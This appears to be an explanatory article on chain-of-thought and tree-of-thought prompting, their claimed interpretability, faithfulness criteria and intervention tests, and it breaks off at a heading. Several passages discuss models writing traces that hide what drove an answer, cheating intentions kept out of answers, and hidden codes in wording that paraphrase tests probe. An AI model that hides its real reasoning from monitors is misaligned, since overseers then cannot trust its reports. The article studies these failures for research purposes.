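# Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting as tools for interpreting and transferring language model reasoning

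## What are chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting, and what is claimed for them?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Tree-of-thought prompting, usually called tree of thoughts (ToT), extends this by having the model propose and score several possible next steps, while a search algorithm picks which ones to continue. Researchers at Google introduced CoT prompting in 2022, mainly to raise scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, and a group from Princeton and Google DeepMind followed with ToT in 2023. People soon began to use both methods for interpretation too. The steps are in ordinary language, so a person can read them, and many researchers and users take them as a record of how the model reached its answer. Some also hope that the method, or even the written reasoning itself, will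 help with other tasks and in other models.

### How a language model produces text

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates the probability distribution over text. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the start. A prompt that contains worked examples is called few-shot, and one that contains only the question and perhaps an instruction is called zero-shot. Neither kind changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

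A language model converts incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities through a series of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. The computation takes place in these intermediate numbers, called activations. They are unlabeled, so finding out what any of them represents takes separate research. The transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it allows only a limited number of consecutive operations.

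Writing out steps loosens that limit. Suppose a model has worked out in its late layers that the long side of a triangle measures 13 cm. Its early layers cannot use this result while computing the next token, because information inside the network flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Once the token "13" is in the text, the early layers can take it as input on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the written text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, and describe it as a form of working memory. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the corresponding theoretical result in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on the mechanisms of multi-step reasoning. A transformer that answers immediately cannot solve certain problems in which the number of unavoidable consecutive steps grows with the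 size of the input, whereas the effective depth of one that writes out steps grows with the length of its chain. This result concerns what the architecture makes possible and does not establish whether a given model uses its text this way on a given question.

### Prompting for a chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the ordinary few-shot prompt only by adding a chain of thought between the question and answer in each example. In the best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer works through 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before giving 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after ordinary examples, but after the worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3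 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions a similar earlier technique, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which were intermediate computations that helped models chiefly with programs. Wei and colleagues added a method that needed eight handwritten examples and no further training.

The gains from chain-of-thought prompting were large but uneven. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, according to a comparison that Kojima and colleagues compiled. Wei and colleagues found improvements only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, the chain made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

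To find out why chain-of-thought prompting helps, Wei and colleagues tested three altered prompts on GSM8K. One asked for only an equation, which helped little. Another had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation, and a third put the reasoning after the answer. With both of these, the model performed about as well as it did without a chain of thought. These results suggested that the steps had to be in words and come before the answer. Later experiments, which Pan and colleagues review, complicate this conclusion because some models solved complex problems after writing only filler dots.

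Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples altogether. Their zero-shot CoT adds one sentence, "Let's think step by step", after the question. A problem that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use as an illustration shows what comes out. The question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and a typical reply runs roughly as follows:

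1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. The question gives two sides, so the hypotenuse is missing.
3. By the Pythagorean theorem, a² + b² = c².
4. c² = 25 + 144 = 169.
5. c = 13 cm.
6. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Kojima and colleagues then give the model a second prompt, which combines the question, the steps the model generated and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it with the number. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, the added sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples were still more accurate, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

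Self-consistency, a further variant, samples many chains for the same question and returns the most frequent answer. It raised PaLM's few-shot score on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4%.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, give a compact notation for all this. Let x be the question, z₁ to zₙ the steps, y the answer, and p the probabilities that the model assigns. Then

$$z_i \sim p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n),$$

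where the sign ~ means "sampled from". The second expression deserves a close look. The answer is conditional on the steps, but it is also conditional on x, the question itself. A model may obtain 30 from step 6. It may equally obtain 30 straight from the question, because 5, 12 and 13 are a stock example in textbooks, while the six steps stand in between and do nothing. The notation allows both, and so does the architecture.

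In ToT, Yao and colleagues have the model generate several candidates for each step, which they call a thought, and judge how promising each one is. A search algorithm then extends the more promising ones and abandons the others, sometimes returning to an earlier step.

### What the original authors claimed

Wei and colleagues list four attractive properties of chain-of-thought prompting. It lets a model spend more computation on problems that need more steps, and a few examples are enough to elicit a chain of thought from a large off-the-shelf model. Most later claims come from the other two properties. They write that a chain of thought provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", because it suggests how the model might have arrived at an answer and where the reasoning went wrong. They also write that the method might apply, at least in principle, to any task that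 humans can solve through language.

In the same sentence that describes chain of thought as a window, the paper acknowledges that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remains an open question. Near the end, it also leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'" and warns that the reasoning path may be wrong even when the answer is correct. Much of the later work is considerably less careful. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 recent CoT papers and found that a substantial minority base methods or safety arguments on treating the chain as an account of the model's internal computation.

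Yao and colleagues make the corresponding claim for tree-of-thought prompting (ToT) more briefly and without a caveat. In a closing paragraph on broader impact, they state that ToT makes a model's decisions easier to interpret because the search produces "readable, high-level language reasoning" instead of only the numerical values of single tokens. Their three main experiments, on a number puzzle, creative writing and small crosswords, measured how well the method solved the tasks, so the interpretability claim is an inference from the format of the output. A sentence may well be easier to read than a list of probabilities, but being able to follow a text is only a precondition for learning from it how the model reached its answer.

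### Plausibility and faithfulness

A reasoning trace is whatever a model writes between question and answer. It becomes a rationale once somebody reads it as an explanation of the answer. Two years before CoT prompting appeared, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either without the other. For instance, if developers train a component to imitate human-written explanations, its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes it faithful.

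Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but doesn't reflect what the model did may be the worst outcome, presumably worse than an obviously poor explanation, which the judge would ignore.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People can judge whether an explanation sounds right, but not whether it matches the model's process, because if they already understood the process they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users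 would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model decides.

In an early study, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had written before correct answers on GSM8K. All but two were logically and mathematically correct. This is evidence of the text's quality, but it doesn't establish that the text is faithful to the model's computation, because a correct derivation of the perimeter looks the same whether the model computed √169 or remembered the 13.

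Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find inputs on which a given method's explanation departs from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for a graded standard that measures how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs.

### Four criteria for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues turn the general notion of faithfulness into requirements for CoT. They call a chain faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the underlying computation, meaning a simplified account that still gets the causes right. They break this down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness, which the triangle explains.

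A step is not causally relevant if an experimenter can replace it with its negation and the answer stays the same. For example, one could change step 5 to read "c = 14 cm" and let the model continue. If the answer changes from 30 to 31, the step mattered. If it stays at 30, the model got the number another way. Experiments that edit, cut or replace part of a trace and check the effect on the answer are called intervention tests. Models sometimes make similar changes unprompted. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model gives the hypotenuse as 16 and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides, without mentioning the correction.

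Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues suppose that someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may copy the line into step 6 and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. Steps 1 to 5 are then correct geometry but have no bearing on the result. A hint test plants a cue like this in the prompt and checks whether the trace acknowledges it when it has changed the answer.

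To be complete, a trace must disclose every factor that was critical to the answer. The trace in the planted-line example fails this test too, because it omits what decided the answer. So does the trace of a model that recognised the 5-12-13 triangle but wrote out the theorem anyway. Barez and colleagues do not require a chain to list every internal operation. They accept an idealised account if it omits nothing causally important, which leaves some room for argument over what counts as important.

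Soundness means that the steps obey the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal setting, the law. A hypotenuse of 16 fails this criterion. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required for faithfulness, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call the four criteria jointly necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as not required. Suppose a model adds the legs to get the hypotenuse, writes "c = 17 cm" and arrives at a perimeter of 34. The geometry is wrong, but the trace may be an exact account of how the model got 34, which is what someone debugging it needs.

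### Two senses of transfer

When researchers say that reasoning in words transfers, they may mean that a method still helps on tasks, fields or languages other than those it was developed for. The early papers had this cross-task transfer in mind. Kojima and colleagues call their single-sentence prompt "task-agnostic" because they used it unchanged on twelve datasets, from arithmetic to tracking shuffled objects. They also report that few-shot CoT gets worse when the examples in the prompt are of a different type from the question, which suggests that the examples give a good deal of task-specific help. Wei and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer, from examples that joined the last letters of two-word names to test questions with names of three and four words. Large models with CoT got some of the longer names right, though fewer than the two-word names, while ordinary prompting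 failed.

In cross-model transfer, an experimenter gives one model's trace to another model, which must answer the same question. If the second model then does better, or adopts the first model's answer, the trace evidently contains something that another reader can use, but the first model may not have used it. The six steps about the triangle would help almost any reader reach 30, even if the model that wrote them had merely remembered the result. Successful transfer therefore cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

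### From prompted to trained reasoning

The prompts of 2022 drew chains from models that nobody had trained specifically to produce them. Many of the traces people read today come from reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length before they answer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes such training in unusual detail. The company's first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model and a template that asked for reasoning between one pair of markers and an answer between another. For each question the training program sampled 16 outputs and rewarded them by rule, for a correct final answer and for the right format. It then compared every output with the rest of its group:

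$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where r is the reward and A, the advantage, determines whether the update makes outputs of that kind more or less likely. No part of the reward looked at the content of the reasoning. Over the training run the traces grew steadily longer, came to include checks and second attempts, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

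Korbak and colleagues argue that prompted chains and trained reasoning traces differ in kind. The chain that a prompt draws from an ordinary model is subject to the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. Reinforcement learning on final answers shapes the trace only through its contribution to a rewarded answer, much as it shapes the activations. The trace may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat on the task. On this argument, a trained trace could reveal more than a prompted chain.

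Because of the same freedom, R1-Zero's traces were often hard to read and could mix English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance. A later training stage also scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness. Both rewards put some direct pressure on how R1's traces looked, so the comparison with activations fits R1-Zero better than the model people actually used. DeepSeek-AI also used R1 to train smaller models to reason. This procedure, called distillation, changes the smaller model's parameters, so it is not cross-model transfer in the sense above, where the second model only reads a trace.

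Korbak and colleagues are interested in monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes. A trace may be good enough for this even if it is incomplete. They distinguish tasks that a model cannot finish without writing down its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to write it down. On the first kind, some of the information the model uses must pass through the text. The triangle example almost certainly belongs to the second kind for any recent model, so it is a convenient illustration but a poor test case. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that, even on tasks that require written reasoning, the model may not use words with the meanings a reader gives them, and other relevant reasoning may never be written down.

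## How does tree-of-thought prompting work, and what does the tree show?

A chain of thought shows one line of steps and none of the alternatives the model could have written. It also commits the model early, because every later token depends on the steps already written. To address this, Yao and colleagues drew on work by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began in the 1950s to describe problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. An ordinary computer program conducts this search in tree-of-thought prompting. Anyone can inspect what the program does, but the model's proposals and scores are as hard to explain as any other model output.

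### The parts of the search

A state, or node of the tree, consists of the question x and the thoughts written so far:

$$s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i].$$

The developer first decides how large a thought should be. Yao and colleagues want it small enough for the model to produce varied, promising candidates, and large enough for the model to judge whether a candidate helps. In their experiments a thought was an equation, a crossword entry or a short writing plan.

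The thought generator, G(p, s, k), obtains k candidates for the next thought from the model p. For long thoughts such as plans, it samples k times independently, since the samples will usually differ. Independent samples of short thoughts would often be the same, so for these it uses a "propose prompt" to have the model list several different candidates in one reply.

The state evaluator, V(p, S), uses the same model, p, to judge how promising the states in a set S are. With a value prompt, the model rates each state separately, giving a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Before giving the label, it tries a few quick continuations or applies rough common sense, for instance that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. With a vote prompt, the model compares several states and chooses the best one. Voting suits qualities such as the coherence of a passage, which are easier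 to compare than to grade. The program can repeat either prompt and combine the replies.

Yao and colleagues used two standard search algorithms. Breadth-first search advances all surviving states together, one step at a time:

```
S ← {x}
for t = 1 to T:
    C ← each state in S, extended by each of its k candidate thoughts
    score every state in C with V
    S ← the b states in C with the highest scores
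return an answer generated from the best state in S
```

The number b is the breadth. Whatever falls outside the best b states is gone for good. This version runs for all T steps, and Yao and colleagues mention stopping at the first solution only as a possible saving. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can:

```
DFS(s, t):
    if t > T: record an answer generated from s, and return
    for each candidate thought z, most promising first:
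        if V(s + z) > threshold: DFS(s + z, t + 1)
```

When a state's score is at or below the threshold, the program prunes the state, abandoning it and every state that could follow from it. The program then tries the next candidate and, when none are left, backtracks to the parent state.

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, calls the program a search agent and the model a stateless component. Only the search agent keeps track of the tree. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to include the whole sequence of thoughts leading to the state in question.

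### A worked example: 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers, using each number exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Yao and colleagues use 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. A thought is one equation that combines two of the remaining numbers, so a solution takes three thoughts.

The example run below uses invented scores and a breadth of 2, compared with 5 in the original experiment. As in that experiment, the model evaluates each state three times. The program counts 2 points for each "sure", 1 for each "maybe" and 0 for each "impossible".

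| Proposed equation | Numbers left | Three evaluations | Total | Program's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 6 | keep |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 | keep |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | drop |
| 9 + 13 = 22 | 4, 10, 22 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | drop |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | drop |

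For the last row, the evaluator might write that 10 + 13 + 13 is 36, that other combinations also miss 24, and that the state is impossible. That judgment would be correct, since no arrangement of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24.

At the second step, the program prompts the model to continue from the two states it kept. From 4, 4 and 10, the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. From 6, 9 and 13, it proposes 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6. The evaluator labels 4 and 6 "sure" and 8 and 10 "impossible", so the program keeps both routes to 4 and 6. The third thought is 4 × 6 = 24. A final call merges the three equations into (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24, which a line of code can check.

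The search succeeded but discarded a good branch. After 13 − 10 = 3, the player can still reach 24 by 4 × (9 − 3). Sharon warns that pruning may discard states on a path to the best solution, and that a search that never reconsiders them cannot recover. The second step also wasted effort, because both surviving states held the same two numbers. Different sequences of thoughts can lead to the same position, and Sharon lists reliably detecting such duplicates as an open problem.

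A tree-of-thought run visits only a small part of the possible tree. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) computed the trees for Game of 24 puzzles and found an average of 3,698 states per tree. A classical planning method that discards states containing nothing sufficiently new would discard 88.2% of them. The original ToT experiment visited about 70 nodes per puzzle, with four model calls at each, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The model's proposals largely determine which nodes are visited.

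### Results and costs in 2023

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They used 100 relatively hard puzzles from 1,362 that a website had sorted by how long people took to solve them.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | – | – |
| CoT | 4.0% | – | – |
| CoT, most frequent answer of 100 | 9.0% | – | – |
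| Direct answer, best of 100 | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| CoT, best of 100 | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| ToT, breadth 1 | 45% | – | – |
| ToT, breadth 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts is correct. A single chain took about 67 tokens, so the tree used roughly 80 times as many. The paper lists a higher cost for ToT than for 100 chains, even though it lists fewer generated and prompt tokens for ToT. This cannot be right if all tokens of the same type have the same price.

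About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, because it broke the rules or left numbers that could not make 24. The puzzle is unusually well suited to tree search because one early mistake ruins the attempt, and a few trial sums will often reveal it.

The other tasks gave more mixed results. On 20 small crosswords, ToT with depth-first search filled in 60% of the words correctly and completed 4 puzzles, while CoT got 15.6% of the words. For creative writing, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. GPT-4 itself rated coherence at 7.56 out of 10 for ToT, 6.93 for CoT and 6.19 for direct answers. Some of the researchers, who did not know which method produced which passage, preferred ToT in 41 of 100 pairs and CoT in 21. But when the model wrote a passage directly and revised it up to five times, it scored 7.67, slightly higher than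 ToT. On samples of 100 questions from two ordinary benchmarks, ToT beat CoT by 90% to 86% (GSM8K) and by 83% to 82% (StrategyQA, which tests commonsense reasoning). The large gains came from tasks that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 failed at them.

Reported results differ even on the main task. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a 37% success rate for ToT with breadth 1 on the same hundred puzzles, compared with 45% in the original paper.

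### What the search log establishes

Outside code runs the search, so its log records certain events exactly, without relying on the model's own account. In the worked example, the log shows that the model proposed 4 + 9 = 13 and called the resulting state impossible three times, and that the program then dropped the branch.

The log also supports causal claims that an ordinary chain does not. The call that produced 10 − 4 = 6 contained the question and the equation 13 − 9 = 4 but nothing about 4 + 9, so the dropped branch cannot have influenced it. Candidates listed in the same reply are an exception, because earlier ones can influence later ones. The log also shows how scores affect the search. If the evaluator had rated 3, 4 and 9 "sure" three times, the program would have kept that branch. Such decisions affected the results on the crosswords, where the share of correct words fell from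 60% to 41.5% when Yao and colleagues switched off pruning, and to 20% when they removed backtracking.

The log does not show why the model proposed 13 − 9 = 4, because it would contain the same line under any of three explanations. The model may have worked back from 4 × 6 = 24 to find a way to make a 4. This exact puzzle and its solution may have been in the training data. Or subtractions that give small numbers may be common in text of this kind.

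A score is hardly more transparent. The evaluator often writes a short chain of thought before its label, as in "4 × (10 − 4) = 24, sure", but this reasoning may not be what produced the label. A tree of thoughts therefore contains many short rationales, each open to the same doubts about faithfulness as a single long one.

In some crosswords that the search had solved, the evaluator still labelled certain words "impossible". One was "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 treated as a misspelling of "agenda". The label came from a gap in the model's vocabulary, not from a problem in the puzzle. Without pruning, the search found the correct grid for three puzzles it had missed with pruning, but its overall results were worse.

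In classical search, a heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal. If it never overestimates that distance, algorithms such as A* are certain to find the best solution. According to Sharon's formal treatment, a typical ToT score instead expresses how likely success appears, and it carries no such guarantee. Sharon examined a range of published ToT systems and found that all of them took their heuristic values from a learned model rather than computing them from an explicit model of the problem.

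When code judges a model's proposals, the log can contain the real reason for a rejection. Sharon describes a planning problem with toy blocks in which a model proposes to move block A while block B is on top of it. A validator rejects the move because only a block with nothing on top of it can move. Creative writing has no comparable rule, so pruning removes the text that the model ranked lower, even though that text may be perfectly good.

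A log can also accurately record a search that contains errors. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ToT organises intermediate states but doesn't constrain how one state turns into the next. For example, the model might propose "13 − 9 = 5", leaving 4, 5 and 10. Unless some code checks the arithmetic, the program adds this false state to the tree and may well build on it.

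Some software presents the tree to users as an insight into the model. *iToT* (2024) describes an interactive system that displays candidate thoughts with the model's ranking of them, and recommends the ranking for "understanding the model's thought process". The display shows users which steps the model rated highly, which can help them adjust the search, but it doesn't show how the model produced those ratings.

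No published experiment appears to directly test whether the thoughts and scores in a ToT search are faithful. The closest work concerns single traces. For example, *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines whether a reasoning model's final answer is consistent with the draft before it. An experimenter could easily run a similar intervention test on the puzzle by replacing the evaluator's "4 × (10 − 4) = 24" with a false sum and checking whether the label "sure" changes.

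### Trees that a model only describes

Some users prompt a model to imagine several experts or branches and explore them all in one reply. The reply can look like a search log, with numbered branches, scores and dead ends. But no search took place outside the model, and the reply does not provide the exact knowledge described above.

Suppose a model answers the puzzle in this way and writes that branch A, 4 + 9 = 13, is a dead end, while branch B, 13 − 9 = 4, looks promising. Branch A stays in the text because no program removes it, and it can affect everything the model writes afterwards. The model also evaluated both branches in the same call. It may have been going to choose branch B from the start and have written branch A because the prompt asked for alternatives. The whole tree is a single chain of thought, or one sample of z₁ to zₙ in the notation of the first section.

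*Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) develops a more disciplined version of this idea. The prompt contains full written examples of depth-first search, and the model continues in the same style without outside tools. On the Game of 24, the method used fewer tokens than ToT. However, the model's text can look like a search without following the algorithm's rules. The model sometimes found a solution but kept searching without returning it, whereas a program that checked each state against the goal would have stopped.

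### Which half of the system does the work

If the log explains proposals and scores unequally well, it matters which of them contributes more to success. Yao and colleagues made a first attempt to test this on the Game of 24 by using a different model for each role. The system solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 made the proposals and the weaker GPT-3.5 evaluated them, and 31% when the roles were reversed.

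Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, investigated this more systematically with open models by replacing either the generator or the evaluator with an oracle, a program that had the solutions and picked a workable step with a fixed probability. When the oracle was the generator, models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters performed almost equally well as evaluators on the Game of 24. When the oracle was the evaluator, larger models did better as generators, and their lead grew as the oracle became more accurate.

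They also ran complete systems without oracles. The figures below are average success rates on the Game of 24, with Llama 3 models as generators.

| Generator | Direct answer | CoT | ToT, 2B evaluator | ToT, 8B evaluator | ToT, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.28% | 1.57% | 0.18% | 1.29% | 1.85% |
| 70B | 3.47% | 10.44% | 10.76% | 33.38% | 33.76% |

With the small generator, ToT did worse than a direct answer whichever model evaluated the steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes are about equally good at evaluation, and recommend a large generator with a small evaluator. Their results support this advice for an 8B evaluator, which worked as well as a 70B one, but not for a 2B evaluator, with which the large generator did only about as well as CoT.

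The benefit of ToT also depended on the task. In Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth, the 70B generator improved from 40.37% with CoT to 52.00% with ToT. The model has far fewer options at each step than in the Game of 24, so a single chain already does fairly well.

These results make the tree less useful as an explanation, because the log explains less about the generator than about the evaluator, even though the generator contributes more to success. In the Game of 24, the generator returns only a list of equations, while the evaluator writes some text to support its labels.

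### Named actions

One response is to make the proposals more informative. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *STATe-of-Thoughts* because the branches of an ordinary tree tend to resemble one another. They used each of several methods to generate eight responses per creative prompt, and counted how many responses differed in substance. For ToT, the average was 1.97 at the lowest sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and 2.78 at the highest. A tree with eight branches may therefore contain only two or three distinct ideas, which is another reason not to read it as a list of the options a model considered.

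The STATe method has the developer write a menu of named actions in advance. In the main case study, the task was to argue for a policy, such as a ban on single-use plastics. Each action combined a subtopic, such as the success of existing bans, with a rhetorical structure, such as exemplification. At every step, a controller selects several actions from the menu. The program then inserts text for each action, and the generator must continue from it. If the structure is exemplification, the claim begins with "For example". An evaluator scores the results, and the search proceeds as in ToT. On the creative prompts, STATe raised the number of distinct responses to between 4.24 and 4.94.

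The log of such a search contains a label for each decision, and the label's effect is known because the program put the corresponding words into the text. An equation in the ordinary tree has no such label.

In the first of two measurements that bear on interpretability, Bamberger and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 1,000 arguments on one topic. It found the prescribed structure in 99.7% of the steps and the prescribed subtopic in 87.8%. The points came in the prescribed order in 87.9% of the finished arguments. The 99.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a sentence that has to open with "For example" will almost always give an example.

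They then tested whether the actions predicted an argument's quality, as judged by three language models. Across five topics, statistical models that used the order and combination of actions predicted quality clearly better than models that used only which actions had occurred. The researchers also used these predictions to choose promising sequences that the search had not tried. The resulting arguments won 78.7% of comparisons with arguments from randomly chosen sequences. As a check on the judges, 288 people compared pairs of arguments about plastics. GPT-5-mini's choice matched the majority's in 72.0% of cases, while two people's choices matched in only 56.0%.

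So a researcher can use the method to see which rhetorical choices go together with high scores. Bamberger and colleagues claim only an association, because each choice depends on the ones before it. They did not examine why the controller chose exemplification at a given step, a question ToT also leaves open. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the finished argument follows the steps, not how accurately the steps represent the model's computation. The method requires the developer to write the beginning of the model's reply, which the commercial interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini do not allow.

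### Tree search and reasoning models

Since 2023, much of the search has moved into the traces of reasoning models, a process that *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes as "reflecting, backtracking, and self-validating". No outside program directs this search. When a reasoning model writes that it will abandon an approach, that statement is only text, like "dead end" in a tree that the model merely describes, and the abandoned reasoning stays in the model's context.

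Researchers can still draw a tree from such a trace. *Playing Psychic* (2026) does this for coding tasks. It records how deep the tree goes, how often it branches and where the model explicitly backtracks, then trains a small model on these features to predict whether the answer is correct. Such a tree could help with monitoring, but it is the analyst's reconstruction of a text, not a record of separate calls.

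It is harder to establish which approach solves more problems, because recent work on explicit search mostly compares one structured method with another. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the Game of 24 with 15,300 tokens, fewer than ToT used in the same comparison. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100% with a method that works both forwards from the numbers and backwards from 24. These scores leave little room for improvement on the puzzle that made ToT known. They also do not show how a reasoning model would do with the same number of tokens, and direct comparisons of that kind are hard to find.

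Some evidence from mathematics suggests that tree search does not always beat simpler uses of the same computation. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested tree searches guided by a process reward model, a separate model trained to score intermediate steps. The searches used more computation than best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score, but were no more accurate. The reward model's scores poorly predicted whether a partial solution would succeed, and they became less reliable as the reasoning grew deeper.

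Besides improving accuracy, a developer may run an explicit search to show which alternatives a system generated and at what point it rejected them. A search log records this, while a reasoning model's trace contains only the model's own description of the alternatives.

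## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A trace alone doesn't show whether the model used it, so researchers use intervention tests. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four, and other researchers have since reused several. Each test looks for one way a chain might be unfaithful, so a chain that passes may still be unfaithful in some other way.

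### The four tests

In every test, the model first writes a chain of thought as usual. The researchers then alter the chain, put it back into the prompt and ask for the most likely answer. In one question, 30% of the fictional Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and correctly chose 7.2% from five options.

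In the early-answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain after each sentence, starting with no sentences. If the model gives the same answer however early they cut, it evidently didn't need the removed text. They call such reasoning post hoc, meaning it was produced when the conclusion was already certain. They point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model might settle on an answer at once and then correctly describe how it did so. If the answer changes, the text had some effect, but not necessarily the one a reader would expect from its meaning.

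In the second test, another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In the TV example, the 24% became 20%. The original model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% is slightly closer to 6. It clearly followed the altered text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the mistake or may have noticed and corrected it. Both count as signs of post-hoc reasoning in this test. Also, only about 80% of the inserted sentences, or somewhat more, were plausible mistakes, so some edits gave the model no good reason to change its answer.

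Paraphrasing checks for hidden codes. Training might lead a model to store useful information in its punctuation or word choice, where a human reader would miss it. To test this, a second model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the original model completes the chain. If such a code caused the higher accuracy, accuracy should fall. The researchers didn't reword whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Unchanged accuracy is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but a code based on the order in which the text mentions things could survive a paraphrase.

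In the last test, the researchers replace the whole chain with filler tokens, each consisting of three dots. The network computes at every token, so even meaningless tokens give it extra computation. If accuracy rose, the model would be doing useful work that the text does not reveal. If it doesn't rise, the model cannot use the dots, but it might still do unwritten work while producing ordinary words.

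### A worked early-answering curve

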